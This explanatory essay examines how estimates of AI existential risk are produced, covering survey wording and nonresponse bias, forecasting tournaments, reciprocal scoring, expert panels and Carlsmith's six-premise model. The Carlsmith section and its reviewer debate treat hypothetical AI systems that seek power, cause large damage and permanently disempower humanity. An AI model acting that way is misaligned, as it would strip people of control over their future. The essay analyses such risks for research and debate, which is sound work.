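The most extreme wording effect comes from an experiment on the public that Ezra Karger and colleagues described in their report on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. College graduates estimated the risk from AI in two different formats. The medians usually quoted are 5% and about 1 in 15 million, so one is about 750,000 times the other. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as nearly six orders of magnitude apart.

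The format with the tiny answers differed in two ways, according to AI Impacts. It showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and it asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. Either change could matter:

- A percentage scale suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100. Somebody who thinks that extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those look like small numbers. With "1 in X", it is just as easy to write a million as a hundred.
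- The lightning example supplies an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Anyone who thinks that extinction from AI is less likely than death by lightning has to answer below 0.0004%.

Because the format changed both things together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The result is a serious problem for polls of the public. Many of these people probably had only a vague sense that the risk was small, rather than a definite opinion that either format could measure, and the number they gave depended on the format.

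It is less clear whether the same is true of AI researchers, and Grace gives several reasons for doubt. A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who thought the form called for a whole number, would naturally answer 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can't plausibly be failed attempts to write a tiny number. And respondents who had thought most about the issue gave slightly higher estimates, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If considering other rare events reliably shrank people's estimates, the respondents who had thought most should have given the lowest ones.

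The first argument counts against rounding but not against anchoring, since a researcher with no firm view might choose 5% because it seems suitably small on a percentage scale. The third is weaker than it looks, as Grace and colleagues recognize, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject. (In one of the preprint's tables, 71% of the people who had thought most about it gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in the next table the same group's median is 5%. The two tables can't both be right.) The second argument is the best of the three. It suggests that the odds format would not bring researchers' answers down to one in millions, though it might still lower them a good deal. Giving the odds format to a random half of a sample of AI researchers would test this, but the 2023 survey didn't do so.

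Numbers that people see before answering can also raise their estimates or keep them from changing. Participants in the 2022 tournament received background material with seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%.

### Who answers

The survey had a response rate of 15%, so it did not directly measure the opinions of the other 85%. This rate is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis that found an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a rate of only 4%. But even with a typical response rate, results can be biased if the people who respond have different opinions from those who don't.

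AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk. People could still recognize the organizers' names, follow links to earlier surveys, or look at the first few questions before deciding whether to take part. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

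Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Refusals like his would bias the result upwards, but one case doesn't show that they are common. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to answer.

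Some evidence supports her suspicion. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But neither seniority nor working in industry made much difference to the estimates of risk. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and their median on the extinction questions was 10% instead of 5%, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

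Comparisons like these can only detect bias linked to traits that researchers can look up. The evidence on opinions is less direct, but it suggests that the respondents were not mostly activists. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can be safety specialists. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median answer to the extinction questions was still 5%. Of the people who answered another question, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

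A modest bias would be enough to change the headline, though. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. If only 48% of the non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone contacted would be just under half:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% ≈ 49.5%

The median would then fall below 5%. A difference of ten percentage points between people who answer a survey and people who don't is plausible, and none of AI Impacts' checks could rule it out. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence of the exact median.

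### Objections to the questions

Some of the critics in Scientific American objected more to the questions than to the sample. Dietterich disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The general question includes that assumption, but the three extinction wordings don't state it, and their mean estimates were higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The criticism is fair, since two respondents may have quite different events in mind. But specifying a mechanism would not necessarily lead to lower estimates. The second wording, which came slightly closer to specifying one, had the highest mean of all.

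Other critics pointed to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has put growing emphasis on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI resent its influence on the field's agenda. Grace replies that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, which would make little sense if the aim were a biased result. The funding is more likely to affect which questions get asked. Surveys about discrimination or privacy would produce different headlines, and Mitchell noted that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences.

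Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees and calls the forecasts rough estimates. She still defends asking the question, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false whether the median is 2%, 5% or 10%.

### Newer surveys

In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split on the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"). Others thought the risk was low and the evidence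 for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

Three people out of 50 are weak evidence about Nordic researchers in general, especially when all three work at the same university. The third group is more informative because a median leaves such people out. In the AI Impacts survey, almost everyone who saw an extinction question entered a number. Some of them may have agreed with the Nordic researchers who refused to give a number, but typed 5% or 10% because there was a box to fill in.

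A March 2026 study shows how much self-selection can affect survey results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard book talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him afterwards. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Before the talk, these respondents' median estimate was in the 40–60% range, around ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

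Most of this difference probably reflects self-selection by people willing to spend an evening on a book with that title. But Kestin and Soares also changed the basic AI Impacts question. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which made the estimate conditional rather than all-things-considered, and they replaced the blank box with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", so people who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same option as people who put it at 4%. Four of the seven ranges started at 40% or higher, and the middle one was 40–60%. People who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale, so the ranges may have raised the median too.

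After about an hour of talk, conversation and audience questions, the median estimate had risen to the 60–80% range and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show that experts are harder to persuade. The pattern among newcomers is clearer, although some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

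In November 2026, researchers also asked 241 language models from 33 developers the basic AI Impacts question. The models' estimate was 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026), and the comparison group was still the 1,321 people who had answered the question in 2023. The models were almost certainly trained on text that quotes the human estimates, so their result does not independently support those estimates.

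## How do forecasting tournaments and expert panels obtain their estimates?

AI Impacts offered its survey respondents $50 regardless of their answers. A forecasting tournament pays more for better forecasts, which gives people a reason to research a question and report what they believe. Expert panels try to improve on one-off surveys in other ways, such as asking the same people repeatedly or showing them each other's reasons. Both approaches have problems when the question is whether humanity will survive.

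### Why nobody can reward a forecast of extinction

Tournaments commonly score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting their real beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, she expects a score of:

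*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

A forecaster's expected score is lowest when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

For extinction, the first term disappears because nobody would be around to pay her less for a bad score. The remaining term, (1 − *q*)*p*², is lowest when *p* is zero, whatever she believes. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore report 0%, even if she privately thinks the risk is 40%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the same applies to trophies and congratulations.

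Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to score in principle, but forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be paid. Scoring also gives them little reason to distinguish between small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference too small to motivate anyone.

One partial solution is to ask about earlier events that would make the catastrophe more likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend groups of early warning signs that are each closely related to the distant outcome but not to each other. Organizers can score these forecasts within a few years. But whether the signs point to a catastrophe remains a matter of opinion, and someone who forecasts them well could still misjudge what they lead to.

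### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when the actual outcome is unavailable. The organizers randomly divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person for predicting the median answer of the other team.

Suppose two teams of five estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100. The organizers pay each person $100, minus $10 for every percentage point between that person's prediction and the other team's median. The second team answers 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 20%, so its median is 4%. On the first team, Ana predicted 3% and gets $90, while Ben predicted 12% and gets $20. The organizers can pay them the next day instead of waiting until 2100.

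Ana can't talk to the other team, so she has to predict their answer. If she expects them to study the evidence carefully, her best strategy is to do the same and report the answer it supports. The other team has the same reason to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

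The idea behind the method goes back to John Maynard Keynes's thought experiment about a beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that other people will pick. Forecasters could settle on a Schelling point other than the truth. If they all expected each other to answer 50%, they could write 50%, do no work and collect the full $100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They also want to admit only forecasters with very good records, since a forecaster has little reason to study the evidence if she thinks the other team won't.

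In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as scoring against real outcomes does. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because forecasters share experience of ordinary events but have none of extinction. If skilled forecasters all make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring will reward them for it.

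It can also penalize someone for knowing more than everyone else. Suppose Chloe, also on the first team, has found a strong argument that the risk is 20%, but she doubts that anyone on the other team knows it and expects their median to be 4%. She would earn $100 for reporting 4% and nothing for reporting 20%, so she has an incentive to withhold her own estimate when the group most needs her argument.

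A remedy, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call "shadowing", is to ask people for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what others will say. Chloe can then answer 20% to the first question and 4% to the second. This removes the direct pressure to conform, but the organizers now pay for the second answer, so they still depend on Chloe's honesty and effort for the first.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

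The Forecasting Research Institute applied these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of either superforecasters or experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout and had to explain them in writing. The institute paid for persuasive explanations, accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, and forecasts of nearer events.

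Few participants changed their minds, even though the money was meant to make them listen to each other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Several participants gave practical reasons in the comments. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten the details by the time feedback arrived, often more than a week later. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted calls to find out where people really disagreed, because the written threads weren't good enough for such complicated subjects. With 59 questions, no team could spend long on AI.

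According to a commenter on the announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Experts who stay for months in an unusual tournament may differ from those who leave. The tournament also began with only 32 AI specialists, so losing a few could noticeably change their median estimate.

The tournament's median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
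|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that the AI experts thought about one AI catastrophe in four would go on to kill everyone, and the superforecasters about one in six. This comparison is rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other, but it suggests that the groups disagreed more about whether AI would kill 10% of humanity than about what would happen after that.

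People sometimes quote the 3% without saying which forecasters gave it. Saeri and colleagues, for example, attribute "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI to the tournament's forecasters in general.

For all causes together, including AI, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The ranking of threats can depend on how many deaths are counted. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. A nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity and leave billions of survivors, whereas an AI system designed or driven to eliminate people might kill everyone.

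The tournament's two questions about AI both count deaths, so they leave out disempowerment without mass death.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk. For extinction from AI, the median among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. One explanation is that people who understand how others reason are also better judges of risk. But the participants who were most worried about AI also tended to overestimate how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their scores even if they were right about the danger. The result justifies lowering one's own estimate slightly, at most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts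 were about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions.

The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022. In a survey at the end, the institute told the superforecasters to assume that human-level or economically transformative AI would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, their estimate of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to about 1%. So their original estimate was low at least partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive in time to cause extinction this century.

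### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament gives a set of forecasts from one moment. In June 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. It can then see whose opinions change and, as questions resolve, whose forecasts were right.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), mostly invites people whom a policymaker might consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. AI Impacts had instead tried to reach everyone who published at certain conferences. In LEAP's first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster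 90 minutes, compared with about 16 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. All participants see the rules for resolving a question before they answer, and some of their pay depends on a proper scoring rule.

The people who accepted the invitation differed somewhat from those who received it. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to answers from overrepresented groups, and the results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but the first three waves were about AI progress, science and adoption. Effective altruists may largely agree with other experts about how much electricity AI will use but still disagree sharply with them about whether it will kill people.

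Asking the same people again can reveal changes that surveying different people would miss. In spring 2026, panelists again forecast how much AI will affect society by 2040, as they had the previous summer, using a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17 points.

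#### Forecasts of catastrophe

The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks. The institute asked for the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them, were:

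| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" and "rapid" describe the pace of AI progress, so the 2% and 10% are not the risks of a gradual and a sudden catastrophe, respectively. Rapid progress could lead to a sudden takeover, but it could also lead people to hand over the economy to AI within a few years and lose control of it without any decisive event. Even in the slow scenario, a mediocre AI system could set off a nuclear war within hours. Either row can include both pathways, as long as more than 10% of people die within five years.

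The institute summarizes the difference between the scenarios as a fivefold increase in risk. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Forecasters on both sides explained that fast progress leaves governments and companies less time to adapt. Slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by the same factor, because a world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation and fiercer competition between countries, and experts who imagine that world will include those dangers in their estimates.

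The panelists also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% by 2100. Experts attributed a median of about two-thirds of the risk to AI assuming rapid progress, and about 30% assuming slow progress.

These shares allow a rough check on whether experts think AI would reduce other dangers, for example by helping to stop pandemics. With rapid progress, subtracting the 10% risk from AI from the 15% total leaves about 5% for catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. With slow progress, the risk from AI is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other catastrophes. Medians don't strictly combine this way, but the calculation provides no evidence that the typical expert expects rapid progress to make the world much safer from other dangers.

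#### Smaller disasters

The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of event, although they had been much less worried about catastrophe in the XPT. These views are consistent, because AI could cause fatal accidents without killing a tenth of humanity.

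Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a major AI disaster, if one happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' probability that one happens gives about a 31% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less common. Several of these are failures of ordinary systems that people have connected to AI too quickly, rather than attempts by AI to take power, so the high probabilities are not much evidence about takeover.

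Three other questions in the wave concerned government and crime:

- **Restrictions on AI.** The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.
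- **Authoritarianism.** Eight of the ten largest economies are currently democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight will become authoritarian by 2040. Panelists with higher estimates argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.
- **Cybercrime.** Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

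The forecast about authoritarianism is the closest of these to a gradual pathway, since democracies often decay over many years. But it does not measure permanent disempowerment by AI, because humans alone can run an authoritarian government, and people may later overthrow it.

#### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Getting a single estimate from LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe requires knowing how likely slow and rapid progress are. The panel's first wave appeared to provide these probabilities. According to the original report, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, 28% to slow progress, and the rest to a moderate scenario.

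In fact, the institute's survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. That is a forecast of how a vote will split, which can differ a lot from the forecaster's own probability for each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing that the two had been confused.

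Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. Her best forecast of the vote is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

An expert who believes 23% should answer 36%. Other experts may have misread the question and given their own probability, as at least one superforecaster said he had done. Because both kinds of answer are mixed together, nobody can recover what the experts believed about AI progress.

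The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the format because a vote in 2030 gives a definite result that can be used to reward forecasters, whereas a direct question about "rapid progress" might end in an argument. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. Both points are fair, but the institute could easily have asked the direct question as well, without scoring it, as titotal proposed.

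The institute worded its question more clearly in 2026, asking for the *probability* that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can do almost all desk work better than most professionals. The median expert said 80%. The new wording makes clear that this is not a share of votes, though the answer still depends partly on what the expert thinks of the other panelists.

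### The Delphi method and the MIT study

The Delphi method relies on feedback instead of payment. Experts give anonymous ratings and explain them. The researchers then show everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their answers. After two or three rounds, disagreements caused by misunderstandings should have shrunk, and those that remain are more likely to be genuine. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate, but it doesn't remove the pressure to conform, because the experts can still see how most of the others answered.

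Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used this method for the 2026 study, which asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, the form already contained each expert's previous answers, so keeping them took no effort. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This is better than asking for a single level, because an expert can say that a risk will probably cause minor harm but has a small chance of causing a disaster.

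With no new precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These included dangerous capabilities and weapons, AI concentrating power in a few hands (18%), and harm from a race between developers (16.6%). With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These are not estimates of existential catastrophe, because the period ends in 2030 and the threshold (a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society) is far too low. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the researchers raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already exceed that every year. The same top level also includes an "existential threat to humanity", as MIT FutureTech's version of the scale shows, so an expert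 who expects a very expensive cyberattack and one who expects extinction would assign their points to the same level.

Press coverage blurred what the experts' estimate covered. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI becoming dangerously capable with weapons or doing harm that might kill millions of people. The estimate also covered financial losses in which nobody died. The University of Queensland's press release (2026) listed the alternatives correctly.

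Saeri and colleagues put the forecasting tournaments' estimates for 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The low threshold probably explains much of the difference between those estimates and their own panel's, and the choice of experts may explain some of it too. Anyone with enough relevant experience could nominate themselves, and people who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that their participants are specialists in AI risk without a proven record as forecasters.

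The 24 categories also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added to get a total. For example, a race between companies could lead to the release of a dangerous model that a criminal then uses for a cyberattack, and the disaster would belong in three categories. Eighteen of the risks have probabilities of at least 10% and the other six at least 5%, so the sum would be at least 210%.

The study doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, and the separate estimates leave it wide open. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance would be at least:

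1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%

If they overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only 21.5%, the estimate for that category alone.

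## How does one person build an estimate from a chain of steps?

Surveys and panels mostly ask for a single probability of catastrophe. Someone working alone can instead list the steps that would lead to one, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. The fullest example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems with the wrong objectives will permanently disempower humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

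Multiplying only works if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people.

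| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
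| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column also contains forecasts of lesser events. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI by 2070, and a 38% chance that such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe.

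His doubts were mostly about the middle of the chain. For premise 3, he expected perfect alignment to be very hard, but thought developers might get a system to behave well in the situations it would actually meet. For premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react, though he was pessimistic about careless developers and international coordination. For premise 5, a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and still very far from the end of human control.

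Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new probabilities for the individual premises. One possible reason is a change to premise 5. In his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review of the report by Nate Soares of MIRI, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking about revising that premise, because a world in which AI can do a trillion dollars of damage may be one in which it can do far worse. Doubling the premise's probability to 80% would double the product to about 10%, even if nothing else changed.

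### How small changes multiply

Suppose a reader accepts premise 6 but raises each of the other five by ten percentage points:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 12%

Lowering the same five by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could confidently say whether premise 3 deserves 30% or 50%, but differences of this size across the chain change the answer almost sevenfold. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

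Errors in different premises could partly cancel out, but a generally pessimistic person will tend to overestimate the probability of each one, so the errors compound.

Changing a single premise usually affects the estimate less. Someone who now considers premise 1 certain but accepts Carlsmith's original figures for the rest would get about 8% instead of 5%.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

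Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. Twelve individual reviewers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half of them were 2% or lower. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their estimates aren't a representative sample of expert opinion, but they do show where informed people disagree.

The table below includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. It also includes Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and a group of superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment consulted in 2023. The last column gives each reviewer's overall probability, which need not equal the product of the other six.

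| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
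| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Disagreement about incentives (premise 2) caused little of the spread, since all but one of the individual reviewers' estimates were between 50% and 90%. Timing, the difficulty of alignment and the step from disaster to disempowerment (premises 1, 3 and 5) caused much more. Estimates for premise 5 ranged from well under 1% to 95%. Thorstad's total is about one in five million, but it would have been 0.7% if he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of premises 3 and 5 and kept his own numbers for the rest.

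Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith give the same probabilities for premises 2, 3 and 4. The tenfold gap between their overall estimates comes from the other three premises, where Carlsmith's probabilities are 2.6, 2 and 1.9 times as high.

On premise 5, Aschenbrenner argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad or indifferent aims, including governments and companies such as Amazon, and that competition keeps them in check. A dangerous AI system would face many other AI systems, and governments could stop shipments of computer chips to it or bomb its data centers. Carlsmith replied that no single person rules the world, but competition among humans hasn't given chimpanzees any power over what people do with it. AI systems could likewise keep each other in check while humans dropped out of the competition.

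Soares thought Carlsmith's figure for the same premise was too low. He expected few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so humanity would rarely get a warning. He also thought humanity would waste any warning it did get, as he believed it was doing with COVID-19. Carlsmith found the pandemic comparison fairly compelling, but thought the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, both much smaller disasters, were also instructive.

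Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but their estimates for the individual steps show that they had very different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if people built them without solving alignment. The engineer thought they were very likely by then, but expected early warnings to prevent large failures. If such systems appeared tomorrow, Wallace's other numbers would imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%.

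The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and lower ones for the last three. They thought it more likely that people would build hard-to-align systems, but were also much more confident that people would contain them. Their 40% for premise 6 reflects a different kind of disagreement, because whether a future run by AI would be a catastrophe is largely a question of values, as Carlsmith noted, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't settle it.

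### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argues that this kind of calculation can make almost anything look unlikely, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. He put the overall chance at 2%.

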